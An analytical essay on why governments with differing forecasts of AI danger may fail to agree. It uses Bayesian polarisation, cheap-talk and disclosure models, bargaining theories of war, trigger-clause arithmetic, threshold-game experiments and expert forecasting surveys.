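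The temporary widening matters if governments act at a threshold. Suppose each government would accept limits on AI training once it thought the danger more likely than not. At the start neither wants limits. After the first result the worried government does, so the evidence has created a policy dispute. The sceptical government would accept limits only after the third result. If the UN Panel supplied one such result a year, beginning with its first full report in 2027, the two governments would not agree on limits until 2029. The gap would shrink to 6 points only in 2030, the year the forecast comes due.

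Reassuring evidence would have narrowed the gap between these two governments' estimates immediately. A result four times as likely if there is no danger as if there is would have moved them to about 1% and 14%, 13 points apart. Alarming evidence widens the gap at first because it moves an estimate near the middle of the scale by more percentage points than one near the bottom.

### Disagreement about what the evidence indicates

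Both governments in this example became more worried, but governments can also move in opposite directions if they disagree about what a piece of news indicates. Suppose both start with a 30% chance that the danger is real, and a leading AI company then delays a model for extra safety tests. One government thinks a delay is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, because the company has probably found something. The other thinks it is half as likely, because companies that careful tend to prevent the danger. The first government's forecast rises to 46% and the second's falls to 18%.

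Economists disagree about how far such polarisation (movement in opposite directions after the same evidence) is compatible with rational learning. Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull (2007) showed that two people with different priors about a single quantity cannot polarise if higher readings of the evidence consistently favour higher values of the quantity. They also gave examples without this property in which, they argued, the two people do polarise. According to Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), only the two people's average estimates move apart in these examples, whereas Dixit and Weibull's own, stricter definition requires their beliefs to shift apart at every level of the quantity. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013) proved that polarisation in this stricter sense is impossible when the quantity has finitely many possible values and both people agree on how likely the evidence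 is under each of them.

Danenberg found that the impossibility disappears when people hold beliefs about several questions at once. Danenberg's example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose two governments are considering two possible dangers: that advanced AI will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the rival would break an agreement to limit it. A relaxed government gives each danger a probability of 37.5%, and a worried one gives each 62.5%. Both governments then learn that either both dangers are real or neither is.

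The relaxed government had given "neither" a probability of 3/8 and "both" 1/8. With the mixed cases ruled out, "neither" rises to 3/4, and its probability for each danger falls to 25%. The worried government started with the opposite figures, so its probability for each danger rises to 75%. The gap on both questions doubles from 25 points to 50, and more evidence of the same kind would never close it. Danenberg shows that with two yes-or-no questions, evidence like this, which links the questions without helping to answer either, is the only kind that can cause lasting polarisation on both.

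An assessment body could therefore drive these two governments apart by publishing an entirely correct report on why a military advantage from AI would tempt countries to cheat. Evidence about whether the advantage exists would be more useful. It may also help to ask governments how likely it is that the two dangers are both real, because in this example each government raises that probability, one from 12.5% to 25% and the other from 37.5% to 75%.

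None of this proves that real governments disagree for rational reasons. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* objects that standard rational models cannot explain why people's beliefs often change in predictable directions. A person who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect new evidence to move their view in a particular direction, because their current probability already equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing it. If a diplomat could reliably predict that each new UN Panel report would make Washington more suspicious of Beijing, whatever its findings, then Washington would not be learning from the reports in the standard way, and stronger evidence might not reduce the disagreement.

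### What a government can credibly say about itself

Governments and companies hold much of the evidence about AI, and they have something to gain from how others see it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what an informed party can communicate when its interests differ from its audience's, it can lie without penalty and it cannot prove its claims. Economists call this cheap talk. In the model, the informed party can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls in, but its reports can be more informative when its interests are closer to the audience's.

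The lecture notes *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) set out the standard version, which uses a quantity *m* that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, *m* can stand for the strength of a country's military AI, which only that country knows. The country sends a message to a rival, which then settles on an estimate *y* that guides the rival's policy. The rival wants *y* to equal *m*, while the country wants *y* to equal *m* + *b*, where the bias *b* measures how much stronger the country would like to look, perhaps to deter an attack. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *y* and the value it wants.

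Exact reports cannot work. If the rival believed every number, a country with *m* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1 would report 0.6, and the rival would learn not to believe it. A vaguer report can survive. Suppose that the country says only whether *m* is below or above a cut-off *a*. The rival's best estimate is the middle of the interval, which is *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. A country exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, or countries near it would switch. The value it wants, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates:

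*a* + *b* = (2*a* + 1)/4, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

When the bias *b* is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The country can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the rival then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. The country cannot credibly be more precise, because *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and for three intervals it is 1.2. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven intervals. The cut-off reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that level or above the country can say nothing credible.

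When a country wants to look strong, an admission of weakness is more informative than a claim of strength, because "below 0.3" covers a narrower range than "above 0.3". For a country that wants to play down the risks of its AI to avoid regulation, the cut-off is 0.7. An admission of high risk is then the more informative message, because "our risk is acceptable" covers everything from 0 to 0.7. Readers of national reports to an international body should therefore give more weight to statements that go against the reporting government's interests.

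Distrust also hurts the sender. With a bias of 0.1, the rival's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and zero if it learned the truth. The country's average loss is 0.041, but would fall to 0.010 if it could commit to reporting exactly what it knows. The country would therefore benefit from agreeing, before it knows its test results, to let a trusted inspector report them, provided the inspector revealed nothing else.

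Communication can fail even when the sender's bias is small. In their survey of the field, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain that such games always have an equilibrium in which the audience ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to send an informative one. Two hostile governments could be stuck in this equilibrium even if their interests are close enough for some honest exchange.

The model leaves out much of diplomacy because it assumes a single audience that knows the size of the bias. A government might want a rival to overestimate its AI and foreign regulators to underestimate it. Blume and colleagues describe work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a public statement can be credible even when a private one to either audience would not be, because any lie that helped with one audience would hurt with the other. But a statement that would be credible in private can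 also lose its credibility when a second audience hears it. Whether governments should report capabilities at the UN or in confidential talks therefore depends on whether each audience gives them a reason to overstate or understate those capabilities.

### What can bring forecasts back together

Enough shared evidence can overcome different priors. *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains that rational parties are certain their differences will "wash out" as shared evidence accumulates, provided that their priors give zero probability to the same events. A government that gives zero probability to a rival's good faith cannot be persuaded of it by any amount of good conduct. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that without such conditions, even endless shared evidence may not prevent polarisation.

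The evidence must also distinguish between the competing claims, and the parties must agree on how to interpret it. Danenberg cites research showing that slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave large disagreements even after unlimited observation. These conditions are much easier to meet for some AI questions than for others. Results on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete arrive every few months, and governments could agree on how to interpret them. Evidence about whether a rival would honour an AI agreement is scarce before one exists.

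Verifiable disclosure works faster than waiting. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. If four countries have AI systems with risk levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each can prove its level, the safest country discloses so that observers don't assume its risk is average. Observers then expect an average level of 3 from any country that stays silent, so the country at level 2 discloses too, and then the country at level 3. Only the riskiest country stays silent, and observers can infer its level from that.

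This chain depends on everyone knowing that the country has the evidence and could reveal it without harming itself. Proof of what an AI system can do may help a rival copy it or an attacker misuse it, so even a safe country has reason to keep quiet. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's October 2026 assessment. When a country keeps quiet, observers cannot tell whether it is being cautious or hiding a danger. Disclosure is more likely to spread if an inspector can confirm a conclusion, such as whether a system passed a test, without publishing the details.

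Penalties for lying can help where proof is impossible. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which larger lies bring larger penalties and the quantity being reported has no upper limit. Every sender exaggerates by a predictable amount, so a sophisticated audience can infer the truth, while a naive one is fooled. For governments, the penalty could be embarrassment when a later measurement contradicts an official claim, but only if someone eventually takes that measurement.

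An audience can also consult several biased experts. If their biases are not too large, it can play them off against each other by responding to conflicting reports in a way that hurts each of them. According to Blume and colleagues, when experts have opposing biases on a single question, this works only if the audience reacts implausibly to some reports. The approach is more robust with several questions at once, because each expert's interests match the audience's on some combination of issues. This gives the UN Panel a reason to hear from American and Chinese experts on a wide range of questions, even if none of the experts is neutral.

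Independent measurement addresses strategic reporting most directly, because the biased party no longer writes the report. Both governments have to accept the measurer, who needs enough access to the systems. The governments should also say before the test how much each possible result would change their minds, since either could explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. But even a perfect measurement leaves the two governments in the earlier example at 17% and 73% after one result. If they want an agreement before more evidence closes that gap, they will need terms that both can accept at those probabilities. One option is a trigger clause, under which an obligation takes effect only if a specified, measured event occurs.

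## Theory and laboratory games: agreements between parties who expect different things

A trigger clause can help only if governments with different forecasts can sign the same treaty. Some theorists of war think rivals fail to make deals because their expectations conflict, while some theorists of environmental treaties think deals can fail because the parties know too much about the future. Both groups can be right, because they have different kinds of disagreement in mind.

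### When both sides expect to win

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. In one example, two states bargain over $100. Either can choose war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

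If each state is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. More generally, if the states put their chances of winning at *p* and *r*, they demand at least 100*p* − 20 and 100*r* − 20 dollars, and a deal exists as long as *p* + *r* is less than 1.4. Two states that each expect to win with 60% probability can still agree on any split between $40 and $60, but at 75% each, both demand at least $55 and the bargaining fails.

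The same arithmetic applies if the alternative to a deal is an unrestricted AI race instead of a war. If Chinese leaders were privately as confident of winning as President Trump is in public, there might be no agreement limiting AI that both governments preferred to racing.

The important forecast for this argument is who would win the race. Two governments could agree on the year AI will match human researchers and still each expect to get there first, or they could disagree about the year by a decade and still agree that the race is even. Disagreement about the size of the prize can make a deal easier. A government that thought the prize was worth only $30 would value an even race at minus $5, and would rather accept any share than compete. An assessment body that publishes capability trends, as the UN Panel does, therefore provides only part of the information needed. It would also have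 to compare the rivals, which is politically much harder.

### Whether mutual optimism can survive reflection

Fearon thought that disagreement alone could not explain war. Rational leaders with conflicting estimates know that at most one is right, so they have good reason to compare what they know. He concluded that something must prevent them from doing so, and pointed to private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, since a state that admits weakness gets a worse deal.

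Fey and Ramsay raised a more radical objection in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), which they illustrate with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. Each then decides whether to bet that theirs is higher. The bet takes place only if both agree, and then each pays a small fee. Someone who thinks only about their own die will bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that Bob bets only with 4 or more, so her 4 can at best tie. Once both rule out betting on a 4, a 5 can at best tie, and once they rule out a 5, so can a 6. Since they pay the fee even when they tie, neither should ever bet.

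Fey and Ramsay proved that the same reasoning rules out war through mutual optimism if the two states start with the same prior, both know when they are about to fight, and either can obtain a peaceful settlement by choosing to negotiate. Each side should then treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence of the rival's strength and become less confident. The result holds even for leaders who ignore some unwelcome information. Similarly, a government that sees its rival happily refusing all limits on AI should wonder what the rival knows about its own laboratories.

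Two of these conditions are doubtful for AI. The first is the common prior. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, modelled two nations that bargain while they fight and start with different priors about which will win. In the model, later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, assumed that opponents differ only in their information, but also treated war as a way of learning. If a war results from disagreement about relative strength, it ends when the opponents have learned enough about each other from offers and battles. AI rivals can learn some of their relative strength more easily from each other's public models, though not from systems that they keep secret.

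Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, complained that explaining war by different priors is like saying that nations fight because they like to. They asked what such priors could represent other than differences in education, culture or experience, which they would count as information. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, replied that their own approach was useful for studying how rational parties with divergent beliefs might settle a war.

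Diplomats don't have to settle that dispute, but they need to know which kind of disagreement they face. Inspections may be enough if the United States and China disagree only because each has information the other lacks. If their priors differ, they would need a treaty that is acceptable under both forecasts.

The other doubtful condition is that either side can secure peace alone. Slantchev and Tarar objected in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that no state can impose peace terms on an opponent that would rather fight. In their version, one state makes a single offer to a rival whose strength it does not know. Suppose that the prize is again $100, fighting costs each side $20, and the rival would win with 80% probability if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. A strong rival accepts nothing below $60, while a weak one accepts $20. The first state could guarantee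 peace by offering $60, but if it thinks the rival is probably weak, it does better on average by offering $20. If the rival is in fact strong, both sides are optimistic, and the rival rejects the offer and fights.

This version fits an AI treaty better, because joint restraint requires both states to sign. It also leaves a role for shared knowledge, since the war in this example would not happen if the state making the offer could verify its rival's strength.

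States might go to war even if they agreed perfectly about their relative strength. Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, where a deal can fail because one side would later have a reason to break it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of his explanations to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems especially create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state on the verge of a decisive lead cannot easily convince its rivals that it won't use that lead against them. A credible shared forecast that one side was about to pull ahead would make the rivals' fear worse.

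### When ignorance helps

The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that negotiators find it easier to agree on fair rules when they cannot tell how the rules will affect them later. He called this the veil of uncertainty, a phrase he took from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. The effect is stronger when rules are general and meant to last, because a government cannot easily predict its own position over several decades.

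Suppose that under a rule on sharing AI safety research, whichever state turns out to lead would lose 6 units and the other would gain 10. If both states think they are equally likely to lead, each expects to gain 2 on average, and both sign. If an expert body first shows convincingly which state will lead, that state expects to lose 6 and refuses, so the better forecast prevents the agreement.

The rule would also fail if both governments were optimistic. If each is 70% confident of leading, each expects to lose 1.2 by signing, so neither signs. Both will sign only if each puts its own chance of leading below 62.5%. The veil therefore works only if both governments recognize that they don't know who will lead.

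Economists have built this idea into models of pollution treaties. In 1998 Na and Shin modelled three countries that would benefit unequally from cutting pollution, and found that they did better on average if they negotiated before learning who would benefit most. In 2007 Kolstad studied uncertainty that affects all countries alike, such as how harmful a pollutant is. He found that this uncertainty by itself reduced the number of countries that joined a treaty, and that learning more could raise or lower the number depending on the costs and benefits. An assessment body might therefore do more for a treaty by clarifying shared dangers than by predicting which countries will gain or lose.

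The veil may already be thin on who leads in AI now, given America's large advantage in computing power. But no government can know whose systems will have the first serious accident, or whose hospitals and power grids will suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. States would agree more easily on rules about these dangers than on rules about the lead, provided that a state could not leave once it learned that a rule worked against it.

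### A trigger clause in numbers

Behind the veil, both governments are equally uncertain about the future, but a trigger clause is meant for governments that have already formed different views. In the earlier example, two governments put the probability of a dangerous AI capability by 2030 at 5% and 40%. Suppose each would lose 100 units from a crossing, meaning the arrival of that capability without restraint. Joint restraint would prevent a crossing but require each government to give up 10 units, and neither can prevent one alone.

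Immediate restraint is worth 100*p* − 10 to a government that puts the probability of a crossing at *p*. The worried government expects to gain 30 and the sceptical one expects to lose 5, so the sceptical government refuses and would sign only if it put the probability above 10%.

Now suppose that a measurable warning sign appears before every crossing, early enough to act on, and also appears in 10% of cases in which no crossing was coming. The treaty requires restraint only after the sign. If a crossing was coming, each government pays 10 to avoid a loss of 100 and is 90 better off. If not, it has a one-in-ten chance of paying 10 for nothing, an average loss of 1. The clause is therefore worth

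90*p* − (1 − *p*),

which is about +3.6 to the sceptical government and +35.4 to the worried one. Both sign, and both prefer the clause to immediate restraint.

When the sign appears, the sceptical government's probability rises to about 34% and the worried government's to about 87%. The gap between them widens, as it did in the earlier example. But the clause only requires both probabilities to be above 10%, the level at which restraint becomes worthwhile, and they now are.

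The governments still need some common ground. A government that put the probability below about 1.1% would refuse even this clause. Both must also accept the sign's record, and the sceptical one would reject the clause if it thought false alarms happened more than 47% of the time. They have to agree roughly on what would come before the danger, though no longer on whether it will arrive. That may be easier for an expert body to settle, and an environmental treaty that adjusts to new science requires similar agreement. Some proposals for AI agreements also rely on measured triggers.

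### How the clause fails

Real warning signs are less reliable. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) caution that early warnings may fail completely, give false alarms or come too late. The table shows how some of these faults, and a change in what the sceptical government wants, affect the clause.

| Terms and conditions | Value to the sceptical government (5%) | Value to the worried government (40%) |
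|---|---|---|
| Restraint starts immediately | −5 | +30 |
| Restraint follows a sign that precedes every crossing | +3.6 | +35.4 |
| The sign precedes only half of crossings | +1.3 | +17.4 |
| The sign comes late, so restraint prevents only half the damage | +1.1 | +15.4 |
| The sign precedes every crossing, but the sceptical government would gain 50 from one | −4 | +35.4 |

Missed and late warnings reduce the clause's value without making it worthless. The sceptical government will agree to the clause as long as the warning sign is at least 2.1 times as likely before a crossing as otherwise. The test result in the earlier example is four times as likely, so it could serve as a trigger. If the sign misses half of crossings, however, the worried government would prefer immediate restraint, worth 30, to the clause, worth 17.4. It accepts the clause because the sceptical government will agree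 to nothing stronger.

Those misses also make it dangerous to let a party control the measurement. When no sign appears, the worried government still puts the probability of a crossing at 27%, well above the 10% at which it wants restraint, so it would be tempted to raise a false alarm. If the sceptical government expects that, it sees the clause as equivalent to immediate restraint and refuses. A government that tests its own systems could also cheat in the opposite direction, by hiding the sign and continuing in secret. Its partner might then restrain itself and still suffer the crossing. A trigger clause therefore depends on an independent measurer even more than an ordinary forecast does, because the measurement decides what each party must do.

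In the table's last row, the sceptical government expects to gain 50 from a crossing, perhaps because it believes the capability would give it a decisive military lead. The sign is as good as before, but if the government holds back after a true alarm, it now forgoes that gain of 50 as well as losing the usual 10. The clause is worth about −4 to it, so it refuses.

Persuading this government that the danger is nearer would make the clause less attractive to it. If it adopted the worried government's 40%, it would value the clause at about −25, because it would expect to give up the prize more often. The obstacle is that it expects to gain from crossing. An assessment body can't remove that obstacle by better forecasting when a crossing will happen, though evidence that the gain is an illusion would help.

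Payment might also help. Fearon notes that states can often make side-payments or link one issue to another, and here the disagreement creates room for a deal. The reluctant government would sign for a payment of only 4, and the clause is worth 35 to the worried government. If both put the probability at 5%, the clause would be worth less to the worried government than it would cost the reluctant one, and no payment could satisfy both.

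The worried government should still ask why its partner will accept so small a payment. Fey and Ramsay explain that economists have proved that two people who start from the same prior cannot both knowingly expect to gain from a pure bet. The bargain can stand if the reluctant government's 5% comes from a different prior, but if it rests on secret tests, that government's readiness to accept a small payment is a reason for the worried government to lower its own estimate.

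The commitment problem returns when the alarm sounds. The reluctant government then puts the probability of a crossing at 34% and would lose about 27 on average by keeping its promise, so it would be tempted to keep an early payment and break the deal. Paying only after restraint begins is safer. By then, the worried government would be willing to pay up to about 77.

### Laboratory tests of catastrophic thresholds

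The trigger example treats a crossing as a single event with a known sign. Barrett and Dannenberg studied a related problem in which nobody knows exactly where the dangerous line is. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

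In some groups, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. In others, a computerised wheel picked the threshold at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had chosen. The students first announced a non-binding group target and a non-binding personal pledge.

Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range exceeded a certain width. The buyer of a €1 chip gets €0.05 back, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, each extra chip within the range cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. A student who expects the others to do their share therefore gains by doing the same only if *w* is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. In wider ranges, each student gains by leaving the expense to others, although the group would still do best by paying for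 complete safety.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change came where they had predicted, between the 145–155 and 140–160 treatments. In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that fell short of certain safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe. In the 140–160 treatment, every group suffered it. Students in the wider ranges still contributed, but many bought only the cheap chips.

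In a related experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg also varied what was uncertain. Uncertainty about the location of the threshold destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about the damage from crossing it made no difference. They explain that a player buying chips who cares about average losses will treat an even chance of losing €10 or €20 the same as a certain loss of €15. But a wide range of possible thresholds makes each person's contribution less likely to decide whether the group crosses the threshold.

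The experiments don't show that governments can disagree about how bad the danger is as long as they agree on where it lies. The students were uncertain about the damage, but they did not disagree about it, because the experimenters gave everyone the same odds. In the 145–155 game, a student who privately expected to lose less than €9.50 would have gained by holding back.

For the same reason, the results suggest that a shared forecast is not enough. In the 100–200 treatment, the members of every group shared the same forecast, but it was imprecise, and every group failed. Even if the UN Panel persuaded all governments to accept the same wide range for the point at which AI becomes dangerous, each might still leave restraint to the others.

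### Warnings that arrive during the game

Governments negotiate repeatedly and learn as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in a game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). The players were 240 students and staff in Western Australia, in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player began with $40 and could give up to $4 a round to a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, players lost 90% of what they had left.

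Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning in round 6 that narrowed the range. On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for those that stayed uncertain throughout. The chance was 38% when the warning narrowed the range to $84–156, and 61% when it narrowed the range to $108–132.

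The narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. The improvement in the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each treatment. After the narrow warning, a total of $132 would have guaranteed that a group avoided catastrophe. That was $2 a person more than the $120 that groups typically aimed for, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

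This experiment makes the Magdeburg results look less absolute. Groups facing a very wide range still had a 42% chance of success when they could watch each other's behaviour over ten rounds, whereas Hurlstone and colleagues put the chance at about zero for the 100–200 range in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round games. The experiment also suggests that a trigger that only informs people must be quite precise to change their behaviour. A trigger clause would also attach an obligation to the warning.

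The players in all of these games knew the odds, but nobody can give governments reliable odds for the point at which AI becomes dangerous. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies of whether not knowing the odds further reduces cooperation. Some found that groups did better with known odds, and others found no significant difference.

### How far students can stand in for states

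Experiments like these are good at testing whether people respond to incentives as a model predicts. The sharp change between the 145–155 and 140–160 games is strong evidence that they do, since the two games were otherwise the same. The exact width at which cooperation failed does not carry over to governments, because it depends on the ratio of damage to the cost of restraint. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the critical width in the model would have been about 158 chips, and even the 100–200 range would have allowed cooperation. Similarly, if governments believed an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than restraint, they could tolerate much more uncertainty about where the danger begins. Disagreement about the damage then becomes important again, because governments that expect different damage can tolerate different amounts of uncertainty.

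The students also had equal amounts of money, faced the same loss and could gain nothing from the catastrophe. The United States and China have very unequal computing power, and either might expect to benefit from being the first to cross a threshold that others fear. No player in the games resembled the government in the table's last row, which hopes to gain 50. The games probably make cooperation look easier than it would be between such rivals.

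In other respects the games may make agreement look too hard. The students made anonymous, non-binding pledges and could not penalise anyone who broke them, whereas states know who they are dealing with and can verify each other's behaviour and punish or reward it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when uncertainty about a threshold is large, fear of crossing it is not enough to enforce an agreement, so countries need to enforce it themselves. Leaders also answer to legislatures, armies and companies, and have far more at stake than the roughly $20 that an average player took home in Western Australia. It is hard to tell whether those pressures would make them more careful or more willing to gamble.

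None of these experiments gave players in the same group different forecasts. To test the problem between Washington and Beijing more closely, researchers could tell some players that the threshold was probably near and others that it was probably far away, then let them choose between immediate restraint, a trigger clause and no agreement.

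## Surveys and forecasting studies: whether informed people converge

In the threshold games, the experimenters gave all the players their odds. Other researchers have studied people who already hold different forecasts about AI, first by surveying them and later by having them argue for months.

### Whether forecasts differ by country

The best-known sign of a divide between regions comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They received replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those invited. The respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had studied in Asia gave an even chance of this within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave an even chance within 74.

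Changing the wording of the question seems to shift forecasts by even more than that 44-year gap. In 2023 Grace's group repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers, and the median date for the same milestone was 2047. When the group asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the median was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the wording alone seems to account for the 69-year difference. The answers are also unstable over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median for the first question was 2060 in the previous year's survey, and that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

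Newer evidence about Chinese researchers is thin and points the other way. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews about whether AI systems might soon improve themselves at an explosive rate. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism, and a professor from China described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented". This fits the Chinese government's emphasis on adoption. But several European interviewees, mainly from Germany and the United Kingdom, were also sceptical, and one contrasted this with the mindset in Silicon Valley. The outlier may therefore be one part of the American industry. The interviewers call their international evidence speculative, and much of it consists of individual interviewees' impressions of what colleagues think.

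Public attitudes differ more clearly by country. In a 32-country Ipsos survey in 2024, 83% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than China's population as a whole. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, not including China, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries. These answers do not show that the Chinese and American publics expect different things to happen, because neither survey question asked for a forecast. People can welcome AI because they expect modest progress, or fear it because they expect a great deal.

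Foreign-policy specialists are closer to the people who negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 of them about AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace, but that the future of the most advanced systems remained highly uncertain. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed nearly 450 strategists in late 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036*, some of whom thought AI would match or surpass human capabilities within ten years. Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) reports that the strategists came from 72 countries, which makes this the most international of the expert surveys. However, they did not have to defend their answers to each other.

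A panel of experts could easily fail to agree on AI forecasts even if all its members came from one country. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts. Nobody has reliably measured how much nationality adds to this disagreement.

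### Six months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether debate narrows such gaps. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or in other threats to humanity, and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

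Critics suggested that the participants had not engaged deeply enough, or that the experts were the wrong people to make the case for concern. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

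The organisers used adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
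|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe, after | 0.12% | 20% |

Even this small convergence owed little to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because the public and policymakers had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. The two sides also understood each other well enough that, in a final survey, each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. Moving the median sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take nearly four successive pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

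Other adversarial collaborations have changed more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could often run an experiment to test their dispute, but nobody can test a forecast for 2100 in two months. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so a typical group of experts might converge more. But governments would probably choose representatives who share their views.

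### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The question that most narrowed the disagreement between typical opponents was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI outside the laboratory could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

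Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

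The score needs a single probability *q* for the finding. The method multiplies the two people's odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability, which gives 22.2%. The gap that they should expect afterwards is then

*q* × 30.3 + (1 − *q*) × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who score cruxes on a logarithmic scale, give 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. So one of the best questions that 22 people found in two months would close about a twentieth of the gap between this pair.

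Blake and Yael would also converge only if the evaluators found nothing. If they found the dangerous abilities, Yael's forecast would rise much more than Blake's and the gap would widen to 30 points, as in the earlier example of two governments with different priors. The average gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael is right about the chance of that finding and falls to 20.9 if Blake is right. The method predicts convergence because it gives some weight to Blake's view that the alarming result is unlikely.

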